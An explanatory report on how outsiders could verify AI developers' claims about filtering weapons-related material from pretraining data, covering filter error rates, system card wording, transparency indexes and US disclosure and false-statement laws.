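# Verifying developers' claims about what was filtered from pretraining data

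## What a filtering claim says and why outsiders cannot check it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gains most of its knowledge in a first stage called pretraining. It learns to predict the next piece of text in its pretraining data, an enormous collection of writing and code, often with images added. Later stages shape its behaviour, such as whether it follows instructions or refuses a request. Much pretraining data is copied automatically from the public web, so nobody at the developer has read more than a small fraction of it. Some of it is hazardous data, meaning material that would help someone cause mass harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Much of this material is lawful to publish, and some appears in ordinary scientific journals.

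Some developers make filtering claims, meaning they say they remove such material before training begins. They filter because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews the attempts and finds that users can get around refusal training with clever prompts, and that a little further training undoes most methods for erasing knowledge. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A true filtering claim would therefore be very valuable to a government or a customer, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a claim is true.

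### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter in unusual detail. The researchers started with 409,935,485 documents and wanted to remove biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge about bioweapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 sensitive papers, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In one version of the filter, the rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which scored each document for how likely it was to contain the unwanted material. The filter removed any document that scored above a threshold the researchers set at 0.0105, or about 1%. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which came to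 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a simpler method at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They scored every document with a classifier and set the cutoff at 0.939. Each classifier has its own scale, so a threshold published alone is close to meaningless, and comparing 0.939 with 0.0105 doesn't show which filter was stricter.

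Recall and the false-positive rate matter more. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Take a dataset of 10 billion documents in which 1 in 100,000 is hazardous, which makes 100,000 hazardous documents. Give the filter a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With N documents, a hazardous share h, recall r and false-positive rate f, the arithmetic is:

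- hazardous documents that stay: N × h × (1 − r) = 5,000
- harmless documents that go: N × (1 − h) × f ≈ 100 million

So the developer can truthfully write "we filtered" even though 5,000 hazardous documents remain in the training data. Only about 1 in 1,050 of the removed documents was hazardous. The developer could lower the threshold to catch more, but if the false-positive rate then rose to 5%, the filter would remove 500 million harmless documents, and Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurts ordinary chemistry and biology. Researchers can accept more false positives. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment in removing text about AI, prioritized recall and flagged 9.30% of its pretraining data, but it says such a crude filter would probably not suit a commercial training run.

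The 95% and 1% are assumed. A real developer has to estimate these rates on documents whose true status is known, and the estimates depend heavily on which documents are used. On one labelled test set, O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a recall of 98%, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target, which implies a false-positive rate of nearly 70%. Yet the same list flagged only 8.42% of the actual pretraining documents. Both numbers can be right because the test set contained many biology papers and many web pages that the word list had already flagged, so its harmless documents were unusually hard to tell apart from the target.

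Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Their best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful). But when they added it as a second filtering step on real data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons-related questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the documents their filters had flagged and found the flags correct. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how many harmful documents the filters missed, because nobody read the unflagged documents.

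### Three readings of one sentence

If a developer writes "We filtered harmful content from our pretraining data," readers cannot tell what counted as harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only generically. Many of the filters it catalogues target toxic language, which has little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "filtering steps to reduce safety risks" that cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but the developer leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

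Even if "harmful" plainly means weapons-related, the sentence has three readings.

As a **process claim**, a filtering claim means that the developer ran a filter. Records can confirm this if they include the code, the threshold, counts of documents in and out, and something that ties the output to the data the model was trained on. A log showing that one large source bypassed the filter would refute it. This is the easiest reading to make true, since even a list of ten banned words counts as a filter. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a very small model, supports a modest process claim properly. It gives explicit thresholds for its check for leaked test questions and a log of 23 rejected examples, and adds that this is "not a proof of zero contamination". Some developers cannot fully vouch even for the process. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the company Engineering relies partly on safety filtering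 that its dataset suppliers had already done, so for that part it is repeating the suppliers' claim.

As a **content claim**, the sentence means that the data contain no hazardous material, so a single hazardous document refutes it. Confirming it requires searching the whole dataset with a better detector than the original filter, because the same filter would miss the same 5,000 documents again. It also requires defining what counts as hazardous material in the data, since a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation, and Rathi and Radford note that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. In the example above, the content claim is false even though the process claim is true. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related technique, likewise notes that the documents its classifier misses remain available for ordinary pretraining.

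As a **capability claim**, the sentence means that the model does not know the hazardous material. A correct and dangerous answer from the model refutes the claim. Failure to get one supports the claim only to the extent that the tester tried hard. Chen and colleagues' chosen filter cut their model's score on weapons-related multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. That removes only about a third of the margin above chance, so the capability claim is false for that model even though the process claim is true.

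The capability claim often roughly follows from the content claim, but not always. Rathi and Radford recount that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in documents its developers had selected as English. Some data also improve a capability without containing the relevant knowledge. Conversely, O'Brien and colleagues' filters were imperfect, yet their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. The same models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Knowing that a filter missed a few thousand documents therefore does not show whether they were enough to teach a model something dangerous.

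A model's ignorance also does not prove that its training data was filtered. A model may fail weapons questions because it is small, or because later training taught it to refuse. Rathi and Radford studied medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge because they lacked the resources for models large enough to show a measurable difference in dangerous capabilities.

### What outsiders can see

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data transparency into levels by what the developer provides. The last column of the table below applies this scheme to hazardous data.

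| Level | What the outsider gets | What it can show about hazardous data |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Documents about the data: size, sources, suppliers, processing | Only what the developer states |
| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | The presence of documents the outsider can already name |
| Samples | Part of the data | Whether that part is clean, and a basis for estimating the rest if the draw is random |
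| Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages of training | Whatever a search can recognise in the data handed over |

A filtering claim is a description at the lowest level, and Shen and colleagues judge such descriptions extremely hard to verify from the finished model alone. Membership queries help less than they seem to, because the developer supplies the answers and checking them also requires access to the data.

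Even with full access, confirming that the disclosed data were used doesn't show that nothing else was. A model tends to predict text it trained on better than comparable text it has never seen, so an inspector can test the disclosed documents for that difference. But suppose the developer from the example hands over its 9.9 billion filtered documents, all of them genuine, but also trained the model on a million journal articles that never went through the filter. Every disclosed document would pass the test. To find the articles, the inspector would have to suspect that they exist and know which texts to try.

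A filtering claim needs the second check because it concerns what is missing from all the data the model learned from. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then on another 50 billion richer in scientific papers. In one version, they filtered the two batches by different rules. A developer could describe the first batch accurately and not mention the second, without intending to deceive anyone.

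The developer has nearly all the relevant evidence, including the raw data, the filter, the logs, the final dataset and the model, but it can only estimate the filter's true recall. A regulator can see what the law requires developers to file or publish, plus whatever else it has the power to demand. That is not much in California, where the state's training-data law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary on the developer's website and, as Shen and colleagues point out, assigns no agency to enforce it. An auditor sees what its contract with the developer allows. A downstream company that builds a product on the model can test the model and read its documentation. If the weights are open, it can also retrain the model, but open weights don't include the training data. The public can chat with the model and read the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its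 training, tests and safeguards.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures. The companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, averaging 15% in that area. Eight of the 13 disclosed none of its five items: the size of the data, the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, access for an outside party, or enough detail to rebuild the dataset. Among the five companies that release their weights, only IBM disclosed any of these items beyond size.

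Wan and colleagues attribute developers' secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits. They also note that IBM met all five items, so the secrecy is at least partly a choice. Developers have a stronger reason for secrecy about hazardous data, because a full account of what a weapons filter removes would point readers to the material. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post explains that the group could be fairly open about its filter because the knowledge it removed was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

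Five competing proposals for checking filtering claims differ mainly in which of these holdings the developer would open, and to whom. The first is to rely on the developer's statement and let legal penalties deter false ones. The second is to publish the training data so that anyone can search it. The third is to let a regulator or an auditor inspect the data in confidence. The fourth is to keep the data closed and test the model, which checks the capability claim directly but the other two only by inference. The fifth and most technical uses cryptography. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset without revealing it, and then proves that the model was trained on that dataset and nothing else.

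## What developers have said about their filters

Most filtering claims are a sentence or two long and appear where a system card or technical report describes the training data. OpenAI has become less specific about its filters since 2024. Anthropic described its filters in almost the same words for three Claude releases between June and November 2026, without mentioning weapons.

### OpenAI, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

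In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used classifiers and a word list to find documents containing "inappropriate erotic content" and had removed them from the pretraining data. OpenAI did not say how much of this content the filter missed.

OpenAI used filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material for GPT-4o in 2024. It reused them for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the gpt-oss model card, where OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI's later statements discussed here are less clear about the hazard.

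OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card describes "a combination of our Moderation API and safety classifiers" that helps prevent the use of "harmful or sensitive content". The card's only example is sexually explicit material, such as content involving a minor. OpenAI also offers the Moderation API to outside programmers, who use it to flag hateful, violent or sexual text. Because OpenAI named the service, outsiders could run documents through it and see what it flagged, although they couldn't know which scores led OpenAI to drop a document from training.

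OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.6* card omits the Moderation API from the same passage. It keeps only "safety classifiers", which now "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* repeats this sentence word for word. Adding "or reduce" makes the sentence more accurate, since no filter catches everything. It also makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because removing even one harmful document would reduce the use of harmful content.

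Other sentences barely changed. The sentence listing the sources of the data (the public internet, business partners, users and paid workers) is the same, apart from the model's name, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025, covering GPT-5.2) and the GPT-5.6 card.

The passage became much shorter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse datasets "filtered through our data processing pipeline", and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. The passage no longer lists data sources or mentions harmful content. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering" among the steps the company applied to some public datasets. The shorter passage shows that OpenAI disclosed less in the card, but it isn't evidence of a weaker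 filter.

OpenAI is much more exact elsewhere in the same card. It reports, for example, that the model's resistance to one kind of hidden malicious instruction rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It also revised the card several times in September, clarifying its alignment tests and correcting scores on a health benchmark, but none of the listed changes concerned the training data.

### Anthropic, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

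Anthropic releases its strongest model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, with looser safeguards for approved users. In its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) card, published in June, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it classified documents by language, quality, hazard or something else.

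Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has the same ten words but changes the start of the sentence. In June Anthropic said it used these methods "throughout the training process", and in September it said "in the course of training". Read strictly, the June wording means the methods were used at every stage, but the September wording would be true even if a filter ran only once. The change may only reflect an editor's preference. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the 5.2 models, released in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found "no meaningful differences" in the training summary.

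Anthropic gives more detail about its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, than about its filters. The company says the crawler follows the instructions website owners leave for such programs, avoids pages that require a login, and is easy for owners to identify. Owners can check some of this in their own server logs, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable record of what the filters did.

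Anthropic judges in the cards that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, even after the classifiers filtered its training data. The cards' sentence about filtering therefore can't be read as a claim that the model lacks this capability.

Anthropic's researchers have been more open about their filtering experiment, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether any released Claude model used the filter.

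### Other developers and the survey of 55 reports

The broadest comparison is Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, which covers reports from Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek up to 2024. They selected models from six leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test results. For example, they took the 50 highest-ranked models from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers. The six leaderboards led them to 47 reports, which they searched for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". They also followed references to 13 more papers. They state a total of 55 rather than 60, which would match if they left out five of the added papers that describe a dataset or a sampling method.

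They sorted what they found into eight strategies. Some developers only choose what to include, drawing on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, or pages that resemble a trusted collection. Others remove material with toxicity classifiers, with word lists and similar rules, or with lists of banned web addresses. A few involve people in choosing or checking the data. The last strategy, "safety policy", covers developers who rely on their own assessment of what is harmful.

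Google's Gemini is in the "safety policy" group. In the 2023 report, Google said it performed "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". In 2024, Google said it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for Gemma, its open-weight family, to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". This describes the method a little better, but "utterances" suggests offensive language more than a laboratory protocol. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's reading of the Llama 3 report, Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the labels later. Alibaba used a toxicity classifier for Qwen.

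The survey found no filtering strategy for ten models, including xAI's Grok-2, Mistral's Mixtral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3, Claude and GPT-4. This doesn't show that these developers had no weapons filter, because the survey defines harmful material as material that hurts groups that face discrimination, and none of its search words concerns weapons. It even lists GPT-4 as having no strategy, although OpenAI had described its filter for erotic content.

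The survey is stronger evidence on how much developers explain about their filters. Earlier developers published their filters and the results. C4, a web dataset from 2020, came out in filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could compare them to see what the filter had removed. Most developers now release neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Many still use standard documentation templates, but fill them with very general descriptions.

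Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of web pages and looked at passages that mention real people. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women, and another removed 0.5%. A developer could describe either one as "rule-based filtering", so readers would learn little from that description about how much the filter removes.

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned the company about its earlier promises to publish them.

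The table compares the wording on training data and excludes test results elsewhere in a card. The entries for Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek follow Stranisci and Hardmeier's descriptions, and the gpt-oss entry follows Fortune's quotation. "Absent" means the wording does not include the item.

| Model and date | Hazard named | Method named | Threshold or error rates | Share removed | Stages covered | Evidence offered |
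|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biosecurity, CBRN | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Absent | Absent | Pretraining | Absent |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | "Harmful or sensitive content" | Moderation API, safety classifiers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, 2026 | "Harmful or sensitive content" | Safety classifiers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
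| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Absent | "Data processing pipeline" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Absent | Deduplication, classification | Absent | Absent | "Throughout the training process" | Absent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Absent | Deduplication, classification | Absent | Absent | "In the course of training" | Absent |
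| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | No meaningful change, according to Mowshowitz | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
| Google, Gemini, 2023 | "Harmful content" | "Safety filtering" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google, Gemma, 2024 | "Unwanted or unsafe utterances" | Heuristics, classifiers | Absent | Absent | Pretraining | Absent |
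| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Toxic content | Detection without removal | Absent | None | Absent | Absent |
| xAI, Grok-2; Mistral, Mixtral; DeepSeek-V3, all 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| For comparison: Chen and colleagues, experimental models, August 2025 | CBRN weapons | Fine-tuned classifier | Threshold 0.939; score of 0.94 out of 1 for recall and precision combined, on synthetic documents | Absent | Pretraining | Test scores of models trained with and without the filter |

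No developer in the table gives a threshold or an error rate for a released model. Even Chen and colleagues don't report the share of data they removed, though EleutherAI did so for its own experiment.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The 2025 index found a similar pattern. Wan and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may come from harder questions. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team set stricter standards for several items so that companies would get credit only for useful information.

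Twenty of the index's 100 items concern training data. Twelve cover how a company acquired the data, three cover how it processed them, and five cover properties such as size. Filtering falls under processing, where the items cover methods and purposes. Stanford CRFM names acquisition and properties as the weak areas and doesn't mention processing. This would fit the wording in the table, since a company can state a method and a purpose without revealing how many hazardous documents the method misses.

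Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The team had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's reports on its own.

European rules had made little difference by then. Companies that signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, scored slightly higher than the others. But Wan and colleagues attribute most of that gap to information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies, rather than information about training data.

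### A claim that could be false

Anthropic's phrase "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" would describe almost any large training run. The example below is more specific, so it could turn out to be false. Its names, dates and numbers are invented, and its dataset is the same size as the one in the earlier worked example.

> Between March 1 and April 20, 2026, we ran classifier W, version 3, on all 10 billion documents in corpus C. We removed the 100.1 million documents (1.0%) that scored 0.90 or higher. We began pretraining on May 2 and used only the documents that remained. We did not run this classifier on data for later training stages. In February, biologists and chemists labelled 1,000 documents as hazardous under the attached definition. We had not used these documents to build the classifier. The classifier scored 950 of them at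 0.90 or higher, a recall of 95%.

An inspector with access to the data could run classifier W on the remaining documents, and a score of 0.95 on any of them would show that the second sentence is false. A purchase record for journal articles that went straight into pretraining would refute the claim that the developer used only the filtered corpus. The dates matter because a filter can't remove what a model has already learned, so a training log that began in April would also be a problem.

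The recall figure takes more work to check. Specialists could label another 1,000 hazardous documents under the same definition and measure recall again. With samples of this size, chance would move a result of 95% by only about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a second result of 80% would seriously contradict the first. But the new documents would have to be of the same kind, because a classifier may do well on textbook chapters and badly on forum posts. The developer should therefore also say where its test documents came from. It can't draw them at random from the corpus, because if 1 document in 100,000 is hazardous, people would have to read about 100 million to find 1,000.

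With one more measurement, the developer could estimate how much hazardous material remained. Suppose it has people check 100,000 randomly chosen documents from those the filter removed, and they find 95 hazardous ones. Scaled up to all 100.1 million, that is about 95,000 hazardous documents removed. If D is the number of hazardous documents removed and r is the recall, the number left behind is:

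D × (1 − r) / r = 95,000 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 5,000

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the recall figure. If the true recall were 80%, the same 95,000 removals would imply that about 24,000 hazardous documents remained.

The developer could publish the rewritten claim without revealing anything dangerous. It could show the definition and the test documents to an inspector in confidence, and the threshold is of little use without the classifier. The public couldn't verify the claim, but an employee who knew the developer had skipped a dataset would have a specific statement to check against what they knew.

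### Why a developer might choose the vague version

Two reasons for secrecy are copyright lawsuits and the risk of pointing readers to hazardous material. A third, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune, is that developers don't want to reveal details of pretraining to their competitors.

A developer may also not know its filter's recall. Chen and colleagues' best score on synthetic documents did not carry over to real data, so publishing it as the filter's accuracy would have misled readers. A careful developer might wait until it has a reliable accuracy figure before publishing one, but it could still publish the share of documents removed, which only requires counting.

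Developers may also have no single number to give. A large developer might use one classifier for web pages and another for scientific papers, with different thresholds, and rely on a supplier's filtering for a third source. A sentence that is true of all three has to be general. A table with one row per source would solve this, but it would also reveal more to competitors about where the data came from.

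A developer may also rely mainly on safeguards other than its filter. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 needed protection against chemical and biological misuse, it listed classifiers that monitor use, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, quick responses to new ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Data filtering isn't on the list. Anthropic also wants approved life scientists to use the model's knowledge of biology, and an aggressive filter could remove some of that knowledge. OpenAI had more reason to describe the filter for gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's monitoring.

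Anthropic probably also repeats the sentence for convenience. It published cards for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, and reusing a sentence that staff have already checked saves time. The filters might also have stayed the same. Readers can't tell, because the sentence would still be true if Anthropic had tightened its filters, loosened them or stopped looking for weapons material altogether.

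That flexibility also has a legal advantage. If a company publishes a recall of 95% and the figure is wrong, a regulator or customer could accuse it of making a false statement. That accusation is much harder to make about "several data cleaning and filtering methods".

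## The case for relying on developers' statements and legal penalties

The simplest proposal is to check a developer's claims only after something goes wrong. The developer describes its filter in its own words, and the state punishes the developer if the description is false. The United States largely takes this approach now.

### What developers argue

The most detailed argument from a developer is in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing against AB 2013. The company, which makes the Grok chatbot and now calls itself SpaceXAI, argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them are trade secrets. California law protects information as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner tries to keep it secret. xAI says that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire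 the ones they lacked, and that its cleaning methods would show them which data it thinks improve a model most. It also argues that consumers would gain little from disclosure because they care about how well a model performs.

Industry groups made similar arguments before AB 2013 passed. As Shen and colleagues recount, opponents complained of weak protection for trade secrets, and legislators cut the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Lobbyists then warned that disclosure could hinder competition, and the Senate let developers give the number of data points as a range.

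For weapons data, safety is another argument for keeping the filter secret, because anyone who had it could test documents against it and learn what it misses. Developers also rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring and access controls, so they can argue that outsiders should judge all the protections together rather than the filter alone. That argument is less convincing for open-weight models, which users can run without monitoring.

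The proposal also assumes that the law already punishes false statements about filters, which is only partly true.

### What US law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the law most likely to apply to a false statement about a weapons filter. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new model. The law doesn't require either document to cover training data.

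SB 53 forbids any developer above the computing threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's claim to have filtered out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" for gpt-oss concerns that risk, but a general statement about "data cleaning" might not. The law also forbids a large developer that lists filtering in its framework from lying about whether it ran the filter.

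The act exempts developers' statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer measured a recall of 95% on unrepresentative documents and reported the figure believing it, the statement would probably be exempt even if the true recall was 60%.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Much hazardous data comes from published papers, so a developer could argue that a false statement about filtering them isn't about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could answer that a model can combine information from separate papers to give help that no single paper offers.

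New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue developers over false statements. The act would apply most clearly to claims about data filtering that a developer makes in its safety framework.

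Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed their data, one of 12 topics that Popular AI (2026) lists in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A weapons filter is a kind of processing, so a developer that used one should mention it. The law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the required "high-level summary" must be. The 12 topics also don't include a filter's recall.

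The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A misleading filtering claim in a system card could meet this standard if customers rely on it. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. To check a filtering claim, the FTC could therefore ask for the developer's test results instead of searching billions of documents.

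In the table below, the SB 53 penalty comes from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the RAISE penalty from The Paypers, and the AB 2013 penalty from Shen and colleagues.

| Law | Does it apply to a filtering claim? | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
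| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably, if the claim is in a required document | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation |
| AB 2013, through California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes, as data processing | California's attorney general, or private parties who lost money because of the violation | $2,500 per violation; private parties can win only restitution or a court order |
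| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, if it is likely to mislead customers about something important to them | FTC | Usually an order to stop; fines above $50,000 per violation for breaking an order |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, while the EU can fine developers up to 3%. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, though Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

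### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary of its data the next day. It argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". On free speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states can regulate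 more easily than other speech. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a temporary block requires that it be likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a ruling may not settle the constitutional questions.

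Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure requirements in SB 53 and RAISE. The Knight Institute argues in a brief opposing xAI that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The bans on false statements would probably survive either way, because xAI objects to being forced to speak, not to penalties for lying. But if the disclosure requirements were struck down, developers could avoid those bans by saying nothing.

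### Which details need to stay secret

In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. xAI had already cited, in its motion, a federal court ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. That is a reasonable defence for keeping a list of sources secret, but a poor one for withholding the accuracy of a weapons filter. xAI describes removing duplicates and incomplete entries, which improves a model, whereas a weapons filter removes data for safety. A rival couldn't learn from the filter's recall which data to buy.

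Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 summaries without suing, which weakens the claim that compliance destroys trade secrets. But both summaries are general, so they don't show that a detailed one would be harmless.

The safety argument is strongest for the word list and the classifier. A list like O'Brien and colleagues', but for actual weapons work, would give an attacker search terms. Someone with the classifier could rewrite a hazardous document until it passed, then post it online for developers' crawlers to collect. When defining hazardous material, a developer can safely name a category such as nerve agents, but not the exact production steps it looks for.

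Publishing only a threshold or a single recall figure is nearly harmless. An attacker who sees a recall of 95% learns that about 5% of the hazardous documents got through, but not which ones. Anyone who can use the model would learn more by asking it questions.

Recall for each subject or language is more sensitive than overall recall. If a filter caught 98% of hazardous documents in English and 60% of those in Russian, publishing both figures would show an attacker where the model is more likely to have learned hazardous material. The developer could publish the overall figure and give the breakdown to a regulator.

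The share of documents removed is the least useful detail to an attacker, and rivals can't learn anything about a dataset's sources from one figure for the whole dataset. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold the filter, but not its overall recall or the share of documents it removed. SB 53 already allows for this distinction. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the full text for five years.

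### Whether a vague claim can be false in law

A developer that ran no filter would be lying if it wrote "we filtered harmful content". A developer whose only filter removes sexual material could write the same sentence in a passage about biological weapons, and it would be literally true. A regulator could still call it misleading, because readers would assume the filter covered material about weapons. The regulator's case would be much weaker if the sentence appeared in a general passage on training data.

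A vague claim may also fall outside SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because it may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one contributor argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another suggests that saying nothing is probably safer still.

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that large developers can't stay silent altogether, because they must publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can still leave the filter's recall out of these documents.

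### How a false claim would come to light

Employees are best placed to expose a false claim. SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, according to PolicyRisk, brief their directors every quarter. The Governor of California (2025) presented these protections and the civil penalty together as the law's accountability measures.

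However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who assembles datasets may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer when reporting a violation. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill.

An employee would also need to know both what the filter processed and what the model trained on. xAI told the court that it gives employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires. This protects its trade secrets, but it also means fewer people could notice that a dataset had not been filtered.

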